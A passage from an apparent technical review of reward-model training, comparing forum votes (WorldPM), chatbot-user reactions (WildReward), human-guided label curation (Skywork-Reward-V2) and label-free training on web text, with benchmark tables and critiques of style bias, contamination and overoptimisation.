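This pattern is awkward for anyone hoping to scale reward models with votes, because the votes brought clear gains only on objective tasks. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that developers now rely mostly on other sources of reward for those tasks. There were no clear gains on the subjective tasks that still need a learned reward model.

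### Style, or no shared preference?

Wang and colleagues attribute the flat results partly to style. Early in training, their models relied heavily on length, reaching 82% accuracy on forum pairs where the longer answer had won but only 57% where the shorter one had. Accuracy on the second group then climbed steadily while accuracy on the first stayed level, so the models were learning to rely less on length. That change would count against them on a test whose annotators favour long, heavily formatted answers.

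To check this, the team combined the model's score difference with differences in length, lists, headings and bold text, and fitted the weights to each test's labels. After this adjustment for style, the 72-billion-parameter model beat the 7-billion-parameter one on Chatbot Arena votes, but did not quite beat it on GPT-4's judgments.

Best-of-N selection with 256 answers per prompt gave similar evidence. As training went on, the selected answers became shorter. On Arena Hard, where an AI judge has instructions to value concise answers, results kept improving until about 10 million training pairs. On Alpaca Eval, where the judge simply picks the better output and tends to favour longer ones, the 72-billion-parameter model's results peaked at 0.6 million pairs.

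Style cannot be the whole explanation, however. Adjusting for it barely changed the results on HelpSteer2, and yet that set shows no trend either. Nor did the adjustment produce any improvement with more training data, which the team leaves as an open question. *Beyond Correctness* (2025) provides an independent check, with 1,800 pairs of creative texts matched for length and correctness. Four discriminative reward models averaged 52.7%, close to chance, and in Chinese a 27-billion model scored 51.2% against 52.0% for its 8-billion relative. (The English comparison is unusable, because the published results give the 27-billion model and an unrelated 7-billion one identical scores in all eight genres, probably through a copying error.)

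Perhaps, then, there is no single shared preference to learn. The Qwen team moved towards this view in its notes to *WorldPM-72B*, where it described a subjective judgement as an average over many dimensions, some of which improve with scale while others get worse. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026), which tests preferences specific to individual users, also found no clear benefit from model size.

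The strong form of this alternative, in which people share no standard, also fails, because votes on mathematics answers predict Chatbot Arena votes 62.9% of the time. A weaker form, in which different groups have different standards, fits the evidence better. WorldPM's accuracy on held-out StackExchange votes rose with both data and model size, even though those votes are as subjective as any others.

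Results from another community agree. *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste* (Tong, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses citations as votes to label 720,341 pairs of papers matched by field and year. A model with 1.5 billion parameters, trained to predict which paper in a pair had more citations, reached 61.9% accuracy, and one with 32 billion reached 81.5%. On papers published after the training period, their accuracies were 66.3% and 73.9%. Judgements of taste can improve with scale, at least when the same community supplies the training labels and the test.

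Inconsistent labels could also flatten a curve, because no model can predict random verdicts. *RoleRMBench & RoleRM* (2025), a study of role-playing dialogue, found that consistent annotation mattered more than whether the data were subjective in origin. But noise in Chatbot Arena's votes does not explain why WorldPM stopped improving where it did. The 7-billion-parameter model, trained on 800,000 StackExchange pairs, agreed with 62.8% of the Arena votes, and the 72-billion-parameter model later reached 68.3% after fine-tuning on other people's preferences. The votes still contained patterns a model could learn, but StackExchange was the wrong data for learning them.

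### What the votes save in annotation

If forum users have their own standard, a developer can correct for it by fine-tuning on a smaller set of labels from elsewhere. Wang and colleagues tried three sets: HelpSteer2 with about 7,000 pairs, UltraFeedback with 100,000, and a collection from the RLHFlow project with 800,000. They call all three human preference data, although an AI model produced UltraFeedback's labels. For each set, they compared a model first trained on the votes with one that was not. The accuracies below are for the 72-billion-parameter model, adjusted for style, with the result without vote training listed first.

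| Test | 7,000 pairs | 100,000 pairs | 800,000 pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPE, users' votes | 64.8 → 66.7 | 65.1 → 66.9 | 68.1 → 68.9 |
| RMB, helpfulness | 77.8 → 78.5 | 79.8 → 81.7 | 79.3 → 80.9 |
| PPE, code | 70.5 → 78.8 | 75.0 → 79.5 | 82.3 → 82.4 |
| PPE, mathematics | 69.9 → 77.2 | 72.8 → 78.2 | 79.4 → 83.0 |
| RM-Bench, code | 60.8 → 69.3 | 67.3 → 70.2 | 72.2 → 73.5 |
| RM-Bench, mathematics | 72.8 → 77.7 | 73.7 → 77.8 | 87.8 → 86.2 |
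| OffsetBias, planted flaws | 83.1 → 89.8 | 87.3 → 88.1 | 87.9 → 87.5 |
| RMB, harmlessness | 69.4 → 70.3 | 69.6 → 68.4 | 60.5 → 60.0 |

The votes helped most when other labels were scarce. On PPE mathematics, they raised the score of the model trained on 7,000 pairs from 69.9% to 77.2%, while 800,000 pairs without votes gave 79.4%. The votes closed about three-quarters of the gap between the small and large sets. The share was 70% for PPE code, 57% for users' votes and only a third for RM-Bench mathematics. These shares are a rough guide, since the sets differ in kind as well as size.

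Scores on subjective tests also rose, by about two points or less, although training on more votes had not raised them before fine-tuning. Safety scores did not reliably improve. Late in its training on votes, the model had become more cautious about harmless requests that sound dangerous. The smaller 7-billion-parameter model gained less on most objective tests, and after fine-tuning on 7,000 pairs it got worse at judging whether responses followed instructions.

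The comparison models had no extra training on forum text, so some of the benefit might have come from training on StackExchange answers, with the votes adding little. Askell and colleagues ran the missing control in 2021 and found that extra training to predict the text of preferred answers, without comparing them to worse ones, did about as well as no extra training. That makes it more likely that the votes matter, although the models and data have changed a great deal since.

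### Training a policy on the scores

Wang and colleagues also used WorldPM in reinforcement learning. They trained two 72-billion-parameter reward models on Qwen's private preference data, one starting from WorldPM, and used each to train QwQ-32B, a reasoning model. The algorithm, GRPO, samples several responses to a prompt and rewards each according to how far its score exceeds the group's average.

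The policy trained with WorldPM did better on all five in-house tests, gaining 7.9 points in code, 5.0 in instruction following, 4.6 in creative writing, 2.3 in mathematics and 1.1 in answering open questions. The paper's summary gives a range of 4% to 8%, which excludes the last two gains. On public benchmarks, the policy gained 2.1 points on Arena Hard and almost nothing on Alpaca Eval, where both versions scored near 91%.

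The advantage therefore remained after optimisation, including in creative writing, where no rule could have supplied the reward. But AI judges graded these tests, and the team reports only the final scores. Without measurements of quality during optimisation, we can't tell whether WorldPM delays overoptimisation or simply starts from a better reward model.

### Reactions instead of votes

Chatbot users rarely vote on answers, but their replies often show whether the previous answer was good. In *WildReward*, Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026) built a reward model from such replies in WildChat, a public collection of conversations between people and chatbots.

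In a sample of 10,000 follow-up messages, 82% expressed no opinion of the previous answer, 17% were negative and 1% positive. Peng and colleagues used an AI model, gpt-oss-120b, to sort messages into five levels, from explicit rejection to explicit satisfaction, with neutral in the middle. They recovered some 12,000 positive cases from neutral messages that closely resembled a nearby positive one in the same conversation, then dropped the other neutral cases. This left about 186,000 responses, each with a label y from 1 to 4.

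Since each label applies to a single response, there are no preference pairs and no Bradley–Terry loss. The model instead estimates the probability that the label exceeds each of the first three levels, and adds them up:

score = 1 + P(y > 1) + P(y > 2) + P(y > 3)

This is the expected label, so unlike a Bradley–Terry score, it is meaningful on its own, and a developer can compare it across prompts.

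The 8-billion version scored 69.7% on the hard part of RM-Bench, where the wrong answer has the more elaborate style. The best of eight conventional reward models, some with 70 billion parameters, scored 62.8%. On RewardBench the 8-billion version scored 86.0%, lower than seven of those eight models. Peng and colleagues also trained a policy, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, by repeatedly sampling eight responses per prompt and training it to prefer the highest-scoring response to the lowest-scoring one. Its average over six benchmarks rose from 58.1 to 62.6, compared with 60.4 when ArmoRM supplied the scores. The average reached only 58.6 when the team sampled all the responses in advance, and they did not try reinforcement learning.

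People often complain when a chatbot correctly declines a dangerous request, and a reward model trained on those complaints learns to penalise the refusal. The team used gpt-oss-120b to find and correct 572 labels that wrongly counted against refusals, about 0.3% of the data. The corrections raised the 4-billion-parameter version's accuracy at preferring a proper refusal from 28.5% to 90.4%. They also lowered its accuracy at preferring a helpful answer to a harmless request from 97.0% to 72.0%, a drop the paper does not discuss.

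An unknown share of the "human feedback" labels also reflects an AI model's judgement rather than the user's. When a message was unclear, the instructions to gpt-oss-120b allowed it to judge the chatbot's answer itself and label it good or bad accordingly.

### Whose judgement the votes record

Votes also depend on things other than quality, since early answers have longer to collect them and voters tend to favour long answers. *LitBench* (Fein, Russo et al., 2025) corrected for both when building pairs from a Reddit forum for short stories. It kept a pair only if the more popular story was also the newer one, then removed pairs until the longer story won half the time. A small reward model trained on the resulting 43,827 pairs outperformed one trained on 395,000 pairs without the timing rule, which levelled off at 65%, and one trained on 1.03 million pairs without the length correction,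 which levelled off at 70%. The test set had the same corrections, which favours the filtered data. Still, WorldPM's rule for making pairs ignores posting time, so the model may have partly learned which kinds of answer people post first.

Forum votes cost nothing to annotate, but they are not strictly self-supervision, because a person judged every answer. A developer who uses the votes also cannot choose who those people were. WorldPM's labels come from people who use StackExchange, mostly to discuss programming and mathematics, and WildReward's come from English and Chinese speakers who chose to reply to a chatbot. The mix of people matters as well as the number of labels. The reward model consistently improved when Peng and colleagues drew the same amount of data from ten times as many users.

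## Skywork-Reward-V2 and human-checked labels by the million

A more expensive alternative to forum votes is to employ a few people, tell them what to check, and use their verdicts to correct a much larger set of existing labels. Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) took this approach in *Skywork-Reward-V2* at the Chinese company Skywork AI. They collected 40 million preference pairs, called SynPref-40M, from more than 40 public sources and used them to train eight reward models with at most 8 billion parameters each. They kept the standard Bradley–Terry loss and focused on improving the labels.

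### The weak link between benchmarks

The team first compared 31 leading open reward models. As RewardBench scores rose from about 80% to above 90%, scores on newer benchmarks could rise, fall or stay the same. FsfairX, an older model, scored 84.7% on RewardBench and averaged 64.6% over six newer tests, while QRM-Gemma-2-27B scored 94.4% and averaged only 60.1%. The six tests are RewardBench 2, the two parts of PPE, RMB, RM-Bench and JudgeBench, which pairs right and wrong answers to hard questions in knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and code.

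Several reward models built on Gemma-2-27B, including QRM-Gemma-2-27B, use a modified loss function or architecture. None of them beat Skywork's earlier model, which used the standard loss and averaged 71.2% over all seven benchmarks. The closest reached 71.0%. Liu and colleagues limit this finding to the Gemma family. They attribute the lack of progress mainly to data, since 16 of the top 20 models on RewardBench shared a base model or had very similar training data.

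### Stage one: people label where the model errs

Every collected pair already has a label from its source, but the quality of these labels varies widely. Over 99% of the pairs contain prompts or responses written by language models. Language models first annotate a pair with the type of task, how objective and how controversial the choice is, what a good answer should contain, and a guideline for judging that pair.

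A team of fewer than 20 annotators then uses these notes to judge a small share of the pairs. They must check facts with a search engine and have a language model run any code. They may consult leading chatbots, but must reach the final verdict themselves. The pairs they judge form the gold set. Language models label a larger silver set for training the reward model, and the gold set is used to find the reward model's errors.

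Each of the eight rounds then looks for more data like the pairs the reward model finds difficult. For a gold pair, let p be the probability that the reward model gives to the annotator's verdict. The pipeline retrieves k similar pairs from the unchecked pool, where

k = 8 if p ≤ 0.5

k = 8(1 − p), rounded up, if p > 0.5

If p is 0.7, the pipeline retrieves three pairs, since 8 × 0.3 = 2.4 is rounded up. It retrieves eight if the verdict is wrong, and only one if the verdict is correct and confident, with p = 0.95.

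Several language models label each retrieved pair, given up to eight similar gold pairs and their human verdicts. Each model labels the pair more than once, and the pipeline combines the labels within each model and then across models. Stage one starts from 80,000 seed pairs and ends with about a million.

The team says that people fully checked fewer than 500,000 of these. The true number is probably much lower, because 2,000 to 3,000 annotations a week over nine months comes to between 80,000 and 120,000. At the reported $0.10 to $0.70 per pair, those would cost $8,000 to $84,000.

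### Stage two: reward models filter the rest

Stage two needs no further human labels. It uses two reward models from stage one, the best so far and one trained only on human-checked pairs. If the best model agrees with a pair's original label, the pair can stay unchanged. If not, language models judge it again, with gold pairs as examples. A stricter filter keeps a pair only if the model trained on human-checked pairs agrees with its label and either the best model or the language models also agree. About 5 million pairs passed this filter without any new labelling.

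The team kept 26 million pairs and discarded 14 million. They trained seven of the eight reward models on the 26 million. For the eighth, an experimental version, they added discarded pairs with their labels reversed. These reversed labels are pseudo-labels, which nobody checked individually.

When people checked samples of the filter's output, they agreed with 86% of the labels it kept and 92% of its reversals. When two first-generation Skywork models did the filtering instead, the figures were 71% and 60%. Agreement between two reward models is therefore weak evidence that a label is right, unless good human labels went into their training.

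### Results by model size

The table compares the new models with INF-ORM-Llama3.1-70B, which had the highest average among earlier open reward models. Entries are accuracies in per cent.

| Benchmark | INF-ORM, 70B | V2, Qwen3 0.6B | V2, Qwen3 1.7B | V2, Qwen3 4B | V2, Qwen3 8B | V2, Llama 3.1 8B | V2, Llama 3.1 8B, with reversed pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | 95.1 | 85.2 | 90.3 | 93.4 | 93.7 | 96.4 | 97.8 |
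| RewardBench 2 | 76.5 | 61.3 | 68.3 | 75.5 | 78.2 | 84.1 | 86.5 |
| PPE, votes | 64.2 | 65.3 | 67.6 | 69.5 | 70.6 | 77.3 | 79.8 |
| PPE, correctness | 64.4 | 68.3 | 70.5 | 74.7 | 75.1 | 83.4 | 87.2 |
| RMB | 70.5 | 74.5 | 78.1 | 80.6 | 81.2 | 86.4 | 89.3 |
| RM-Bench | 75.4 | 74.4 | 78.7 | 81.6 | 82.6 | 92.8 | 96.0 |
| JudgeBench | 70.2 | 67.6 | 72.9 | 69.5 | 73.4 | 80.0 | 83.4 |
| Average | 73.8 | 70.9 | 75.2 | 77.8 | 79.3 | 85.8 | 88.6 |

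The 1.7-billion-parameter model has a higher average score than the 70-billion-parameter one and beats it on five of the seven benchmarks, losing on the two versions of RewardBench. The base model matters about as much as size. With the same 26 million pairs, the Llama model averages 6.5 points higher than the Qwen model of equal size. The Llama model is also much harder to mislead with style than INF-ORM, scoring 86.5% against 54.0% on the hard part of RM-Bench.

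The team also compared several models' judgments with people's on a private test set. The 8-billion-parameter Llama model agreed with people 81.2% of the time, GPT-4o 74.3%, and the 1.7-billion-parameter model 71.0%. The 1.7-billion-parameter model's benchmark average is almost five points higher than GPT-4o's, so its benchmark lead may overstate how well it judges new material.

### Did volume or checking do the work?

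To separate the two, Liu and colleagues trained reward models on the same growing pool but treated its labels in different ways. They used an early version of the data with 16 million pairs and averaged scores over six benchmarks, excluding RewardBench 2.

| Treatment of the labels | Seed data | After eight rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Original labels | 70.0 | 72.2 |
| Filtered by models alone | 71.0 | 74.2 |
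| Filtered by models alone, rejected pairs reversed | 70.5 | 74.5 |
| Filtered with human guidance | 71.0 | 79.0 |
| Filtered with human guidance, rejected pairs reversed | 73.0 | 83.0 |

More data alone helped very little. Adding 12 million unchecked pairs did not raise the score above the initial seed model's. In a separate test, combining all the popular public preference sets gave an average of 68.9% over seven benchmarks, slightly below the 69.4% from the best single set. The better results in the table cannot come from extra data, because filtering removes pairs and reversing labels only reuses pairs already in the pool.

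Without the human labels, the score was 8.5 points lower by the eighth round. People may contribute more than this, because the run without them reused pairs from the guided run, which had found them partly by looking for data similar to human-labelled errors. The team did not take the unguided version through stage two.

In experiments on a single round, human curation raised the seed model's score by 2.3 points, while filtering by language models without guidance raised it by 0.1. Showing the language models similar gold pairs improved on their unguided labels by 0.9 points.

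A further test varied what annotators were given. When they saw only the conversation and the two responses, their labels added 0.4 points. The notes raised the gain to 1.1 points, and the full protocol, with search engines and chatbots, raised it to 3.2. Reward models trained on the three batches of data had differed by up to 0.6 points before the test, so the 0.4-point gain could be chance. Most of the benefit came from people looking things up and running the code, so an untrained crowd giving its first impressions would probably not have produced it.

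Unaided annotators matched the gold verdicts on 81% of objective pairs, while language models guided by gold examples matched them on 93%. This comparison somewhat favours the models, because the gold verdicts came from people using notes and tools.

More data helped once the labels were sound. Human-guided filtering reached 79.0% with under a million pairs, and the finished Llama model, trained on 26 million, averages 86.1% on the same six benchmarks. The data also changed between the two, so the difference is only a rough guide to the effect of volume. Returns diminished, as the law for preference data would predict. An 8-billion-parameter model passed the best earlier 70-billion-parameter one after only 290,000 pairs of its training run on the 16 million.

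### Training and selecting with the scores

In best-of-N selection on PPE's correctness tasks, accuracy kept rising with N for every V2 model, except the 1.7-billion-parameter model on GPQA. PPE supplies 32 responses per prompt, which limits the KL divergence from the original policy to about 2.5 nats. This is mild optimisation pressure compared with the 1,000 or more samples Gao and colleagues used to study overoptimisation.

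The team also trained policies by reinforcement learning and graded them on four chat benchmarks. The average score of a fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B rose from 33.2 to 40.9 with the 8-billion-parameter V2 reward model, but only to 34.4 with Skywork's earlier 27-billion-parameter one. For Qwen2.5-7B, the average rose from 40.0 to 52.3 with the new model and to 49.0 with the older one. Both policies trained with the V2 model scored about a point higher than the official chat versions of the same models.

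The gain therefore carried over to trained policies. However, the policies were trained on prompts from the same pool as the reward model's own data, so the reward model was scoring responses to familiar kinds of prompt. Like WorldPM, Skywork-Reward-V2 reports only final scores, so any overoptimisation during training would not show.

### Tests by other researchers

Efforts to remove a bias towards long answers seem to have gone too far. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five reward models, three of them from the V2 series, on concise and wordy versions of correct answers to school mathematics problems. Several of the newer models penalised the wordy versions, and sometimes preferred a short wrong answer to a long correct one. All five also preferred a wrong answer stated directly to the same answer expressed with doubt. Expressing doubt in correct answers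 lowered accuracy by 22.6% on average.

Luo, Cao and colleagues (2026) report a worse result for V2 in *Evaluating Reward Model Generalization via Pairwise Maximum Discrepancy Competitions*. They rewrote prompts from six benchmarks to make them unfamiliar, collected responses from 20 language models, and selected the pairs of responses on which two reward models disagreed most. Claude Sonnet 4 judged which reward model was right. The 8-billion-parameter Llama version of V2 came last among ten reward models, agreeing with the judge on 24.9% of its pairs. Skywork's first-generation 27-billion-parameter model came first with 91.6%.

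These percentages differ from ordinary accuracies because the test uses only disputed pairs, so one model's success is usually another's failure and the average is close to 50%. The method also rescales each model's scores by their highest and lowest values, so a few extreme scores can influence which pairs are chosen. Even so, the judge agreed with a majority of three human researchers on 94.5% of 200 pairs, and the ranking was stable over five runs. Some of the published failures again involve choosing a short answer when the question called for a fuller one. QRM-Gemma-2-27B, which did badly on the newer benchmarks, came second here, so a good average over seven benchmarks doesn't guarantee good judgement on a different selection of pairs.

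Precise instructions are another weak point. *Support Vector Rubrics* (2026) reports that a Skywork reward model had the best average on three reward benchmarks but scored 64.1% on following precise instructions, compared with 81.9% for a method that judges by written criteria. The Skywork model was far better than that method on safety.

### Possible overlap with the benchmarks

Public preference data may contain benchmark questions, as Skywork's first preference set did. According to *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (2026), the cleaned version of that set, which later became the seed data for V2, left out 4,957 pairs that overlapped with RewardBench prompts.

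For V2, the team removed every pair that shared a run of 13 words or word fragments with a benchmark prompt. A later check for runs as short as five, in responses as well as prompts, found no further true overlap. This kind of matching can miss a paraphrased question or a multiple-choice question whose options have been reordered.

Zhilin Wang, who led the work on HelpSteer2, suspected the V2 results because they improved so much on every benchmark at once. In *Open-Data Reward Model Evaluations are Dead* (2025), Wang tested them indirectly. The knowledge questions in JudgeBench include an instruction to repeat the answer letter five times, which doesn't affect which answer is correct. Wang removed this instruction and the repeated letters from all 154 questions.

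The version trained with reversed pairs lost 13.6 points of accuracy, or about 21 questions. Four other 8-billion-parameter Skywork models, including the main Llama version of V2, lost between 4.6 and 5.9 points. This is a reason to distrust the experimental model's extra gains, at least on JudgeBench, but no special reason to distrust the main model's. The test covers one part of one benchmark, and Wang could not examine the training data because Skywork had not released them.

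Training data can also resemble a test without containing it. Two of the public datasets the team compared are collections of Chatbot Arena votes, which are also the source of PPE's preference pairs. Training on one of them alone gave 69.4% on those pairs, the highest score of any single dataset, despite a poor average on other benchmarks. Some of the apparent generalisation on PPE may therefore come from training on the same voters' preferences.

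### Stronger labellers and new domains

The method depends heavily on the language models that do most of the labelling. Judging together, these models averaged 86.0% on the seven benchmarks, almost the same as the main Llama reward model. They scored higher than it where answers are right or wrong (87.8% against 80.0% on JudgeBench) and somewhat lower on benchmarks with more subjective judgements. The small reward model mainly makes judgements of this quality practical for millions of calls.

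That result also makes the case for human labels less certain. The labellers in the early rounds included GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, both from 2024, while the combined judges also included later models that could search the web. Liu and colleagues could not afford to run the strongest reasoning models over the whole collection. Unguided labels from current models might close some of the 8.5-point gap, but nobody has repeated the experiment with them.

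Human checking is also hardest to obtain where it would be most useful. The annotators found many pairs that only a specialist could judge. They had no paid experts, so they relied on language models with tools. They prioritised objective, uncontroversial pairs and discarded pairs they could not decide. About three-quarters of the resulting pairs are objective, and over 95% are in English. Creative writing accounts for 4.1% and role-playing for 0.37%.

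A developer entering a new field would need gold pairs from that field. Without them, the language models would have no relevant examples to follow, and the human-trained filter would be applied to unfamiliar material. The cost of human labelling therefore depends more on the number of fields, and the price of expertise in each, than on the total number of pairs. Selecting which pairs people label can reduce that cost. *RLTHF* (2025) did this on two datasets and matched the accuracy of full human annotation with 6–7% of the human labels. But both were existing datasets of ordinary preferences, and the Skywork experiments do not measure how many gold pairs an unfamiliar field would need.

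## Reward models trained on raw web text

Forum votes and human-checked labels both require someone to compare two answers. Fan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Reward Modeling without Human Supervision*, trained reward models on ordinary web pages instead. They cut each passage in two and trained the model to score the real second half above second halves from other passages. They call this reward-based scaling.

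### Turning text into comparisons

Most of the experiments use FineMath, a collection of mathematical web pages. The team joined the pages end to end and split the text into passages of 1,536 tokens (words or word fragments). The first 512 tokens of each passage are the prompt and the remaining 1,024 are the response. The set they released on Hugging Face has about 7,000 passages, or 11 million tokens.

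During training, the model takes a batch of B passages and scores every beginning with every continuation. In a batch of three, the scores might be:

| | Continuation 1 | Continuation 2 | Continuation 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beginning 1 | 2.0 | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| Beginning 2 | 0.0 | 1.0 | 1.5 |
| Beginning 3 | −1.0 | 0.5 | 1.5 |

The true continuations lie on the diagonal. The loss compares each diagonal score with the other two in its row, which makes six comparisons. The model gets five right, but it scores beginning 2 higher with continuation 3 than with its true continuation. That mistake has a Bradley–Terry loss of 0.97, about half the total of 1.96. The batch loss is the average over the six comparisons, 0.33.

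A batch of B passages gives B(B − 1) comparisons, so 8 passages give 56 and 32 passages give 992. Researchers call the borrowed continuations "in-batch negatives." They require no extra text, but the model has to score all B² combinations. At B = 32, one pass over 7,000 passages requires scoring 224,000 combinations, which means processing about 340 million tokens.

In-batch negatives also remove some shortcuts. Each continuation is the preferred one after its own beginning and a rejected one after every other beginning. A model that ignored the beginnings and always scored continuation 1 above continuation 2 would rank the pair correctly after beginning 1 and incorrectly, by the same margin, after beginning 2. The combined loss on these two comparisons is smallest when the scores are equal, so a model can't lower it by favouring a particular style or author regardless of the beginning. It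 can't use length either, because all the continuations are equally long.

### Centring the scores

Because the Bradley–Terry loss depends only on differences between scores, nothing stops all the scores in a row from drifting up or down together. The loss also keeps falling as the model widens the gaps it already gets right, which encourages extreme scores. Fan and colleagues therefore add a centring term:

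loss = Bradley–Terry loss + 0.01 × average over rows of (true score² + mean of the mismatched scores²)

In the example, this term adds 0.03 to the loss. If every score in row 2 were 10 higher, the term would add 0.81, more than twice the Bradley–Terry loss.

Preventing drift can't be the reason centring helps with best-of-N selection, though. Best-of-N compares responses to the same prompt, so an equal shift in all their scores never changes the winner. The explanation must lie in the other effect of the squares. For a true score a and a mismatched score b,

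a² + b² = (a + b)²/2 + (a − b)²/2

The first part pulls the average of the two scores towards zero, and the second penalises the gap between them. With a weight of 0.01, widening the gap beyond about 3.4 no longer reduces the loss, even for a comparison the model always gets right. Fan and colleagues observed gaps of around 4. The limit probably matters because the labels are noisy. Some mismatched continuations would fit quite well, and a model that can keep reducing its loss by becoming more confident will learn accidental patterns in the data.

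Centring had a large effect on selection. When Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct answered the school mathematics problems in GSM8K, best-of-N with a centred reward model raised accuracy by 5.2 points, against 2.8 without centring. The uncentred model did best at small N and then deteriorated until its choices were worse than random. N went no higher than 32, so the uncentred model failed under quite mild optimisation. Even the 2.8-point gain overstates its usefulness, because Fan and colleagues report the highest accuracy on each curve, and a developer would not know at which N to stop.

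### Which choices mattered

Fan and colleagues varied the training recipe on the base model Llama-3.2-3B. The table shows the gains on RewardBench 2, in percentage points, over the same model before reward training.

| Recipe | Mathematics | Safety | Other subsets | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard (FineMath, batches of 32, cuts within sentences, centring) | +16.1 | +5.4 | +7.4 | +7.7 |
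| Batches of 16 | +10.7 | +8.3 | +7.7 | +6.7 |
| Batches of 8 | +9.6 | +3.4 | +0.6 | +1.0 |
| Text from InfiMM-WebMath | +14.2 | +4.4 | +5.1 | +5.3 |
| Cuts only between sentences | +4.6 | +1.7 | +3.5 | +0.8 |
| No centring | +16.9 | +5.9 | +8.6 | +6.4 |

Larger batches kept improving results in mathematics, while the other gains levelled off or fell beyond a batch size of 16. The choice of corpus also mattered, but both corpora had been filtered to keep only pages rated highly for quality, so the data reflected some judgement of quality before training started.

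The position of the cut made the biggest difference. Fan and colleagues suggest that cutting within a sentence makes the mismatched continuations harder to reject. It seems just as plausible that it makes them easier to reject, since the true continuation has to finish the interrupted sentence and few others will. That would give the model a clear example of one piece of text following from another. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the cut, because the version that kept sentences whole also packed the text into passages differently and added end markers.

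These gains are peaks, and the categories peaked at different times, so no single saved model had all the gains listed in a row of the table. With cuts between sentences, for example, the overall gain of 0.8 is smaller than the gain in every category, which would be impossible if the average and the category gains were measured at the same time. Scores also vary by chance. Over five random seeds, the untrained 3-billion-parameter model averaged about 26% on RewardBench 2, with a 95% confidence interval from 22.3% to 29.7%, so a difference of one or two points between recipes may be due to chance.

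The paper offers fairly little evidence for the "scaling" in its title. Accuracy rose steadily over the 11 million tokens, but InfiMM-WebMath alone has about 40 billion before filtering, over 3,000 times as many. Whether the gains would continue with more data is an open question, but testing it should take little compute.

### Beyond mathematics

Training on mathematical text also improved the models' judgements about safety and general requests. Their absolute scores are modest, and the two Llama models score not far above the 25% that guessing would give on RewardBench 2.

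| Starting model | RewardBench | RewardBench 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 1B | 60.0 | 33.2 |
| Llama 3B | 65.6 | 36.2 |
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | 70.0 | 46.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 73.8 | 57.0 |

On RewardBench 2, even the smallest Skywork-Reward-V2 model from Liu and colleagues beats the best of these models, and the 8B versions built on Qwen3 and Llama 3.1 are 21 and 27 points ahead. Fan and colleagues point out that all four of their models rank in the top ten for their size, but each size group has at most twelve models. The Llama 1B model came third of four, the two 3B models eighth and ninth of twelve, and the 7B model fifth of eleven.

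Much of the 57.0% probably predates the reward training. The paper's summary gives 7.7 points as the largest average gain on any model, so the 7B model would have started at 49% or higher. That model had already been instruction-tuned, which relies on answers that people wrote or approved, so "without human supervision" describes only the reward training.

Fan and colleagues also tried best-of-N selection outside mathematics. Accuracy generally rose with N, most clearly for the 7B reward model. Skywork's models were better in most settings, although the 7B model matched or beat at least one of them on MATH500, a set of competition problems, and on ToxiGen, a test about hateful statements. Skywork's lead shrank as the policies got stronger. This may have little to do with the reward models, because a strong policy's answers are more often correct whichever one they pick.

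ToxiGen is also a narrow test of safety, because the policy only answers yes or no to whether a statement is hateful. A reward model can do well by matching a one-word answer to a statement, even if it cannot recognise a good reply to a dangerous request.

### Policy training and the untrained control

In the most informative experiment, Fan and colleagues trained policies on the 7B model's scores, using GRPO with eight responses per prompt. For comparison, they ran the same training with two Skywork-Reward-V2 models and with an untrained version of their own reward model.

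The untrained version was Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with random starting weights in its head, the final layer that outputs the score. Entries are the percentage of test problems the policy solved.

| Source of the reward | 3B policy, MATH | 3B policy, GSM8K | 8B policy, MATH | 8B policy, GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 26.8 | 78.9 | 42.3 | 87.6 |
| Untrained head | 39.9 | 81.2 | 42.8 | 87.9 |
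| Web text, 7B | 42.0 | 82.3 | 43.7 | 88.6 |
| Skywork V2, Llama 3B | 43.9 | 81.9 | 46.5 | 88.4 |
| Skywork V2, Llama 8B | 41.9 | 83.3 | 44.7 | 88.2 |

The smaller policy's MATH score rose 15.2 points with the web-text reward model, compared with 13.1 points with the untrained head used as a control. Across the four settings, training on web text added between 0.7 and 2.1 points over the control. The consistent gain is encouraging, but 0.7 points is only about nine of GSM8K's 1,319 test problems.

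It is unclear why random weights would help. Reversing the sign of every weight in a head would reverse all its rankings, so an untrained head should be about as likely to harm a policy as to help it. Fan and colleagues tested only the seed from which their trained model had started, and that seed may have been lucky. Other explanations don't depend on how the head ranks answers. Answers were limited to 512 tokens and a program had to extract the result, so a policy could improve just by finishing within the limit and using the right format. Each trained policy's score is also its best over five passes through the data, which raises every row except the first.

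Reporting the best result also hides any later decline, so the table can't show whether the web-text model resists overoptimisation. A simple rule could have checked the answers in both tasks, so the experiment doesn't show that the scores can guide a policy in open-ended work.

The Skywork models outperformed the web-text model mainly on MATH, where the smaller one led by 1.9 points with the 3B policy and 2.8 with the 8B policy. On GSM8K, the three trained reward models finished within 1.4 points of one another. The web-text model and the larger Skywork model differed by 27 points on RewardBench 2 but by a point or less in every policy run, and neither was always ahead. Either training on web text helps reward models more than the benchmark suggests, or these tasks are poor at telling reward models apart. A reward model with random weights also did well, which favours the second explanation.

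### Web text as a first stage

Label-free training can also complement preference data. Fan and colleagues used it as a stage before training on RLHFMix1, a curated preference set. The preference data raised the RewardBench 2 score by 6.5 points when training started from the Llama 3B base model, and by 10.4 points when it started from the web-text reward model. Starting from the web-text model helped most in safety, where the gain rose from 8.1 to 24.4 points.

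Starting from Meta's instruction-tuned version of the same model worked even better, with an overall gain of 13.1 points. The web-text stage did slightly better than instruction tuning on safety and mathematics but much worse on the remaining subsets. Since developers can usually download an instruction-tuned model, it would be more useful to test whether adding the web-text stage improves that model. The experiment also didn't vary the amount of preference data, so it doesn't show how many labels the web-text stage saves. Ordinary next-word training on the same passages would be another fair baseline, as it was for Askell and colleagues' forum data.

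The savings from using web text depend on which labels it replaces. Fan and colleagues estimated the cost of recreating ten public preference sets, using GPT-4o to write and judge the responses. The estimates total about $5,700 for 849,000 pairs, or less than a cent each. Labels from an AI judge are already cheap, so web text is more useful when a developer would otherwise pay specialists or wants to avoid an AI judge's biases.

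### Why matching text might teach quality

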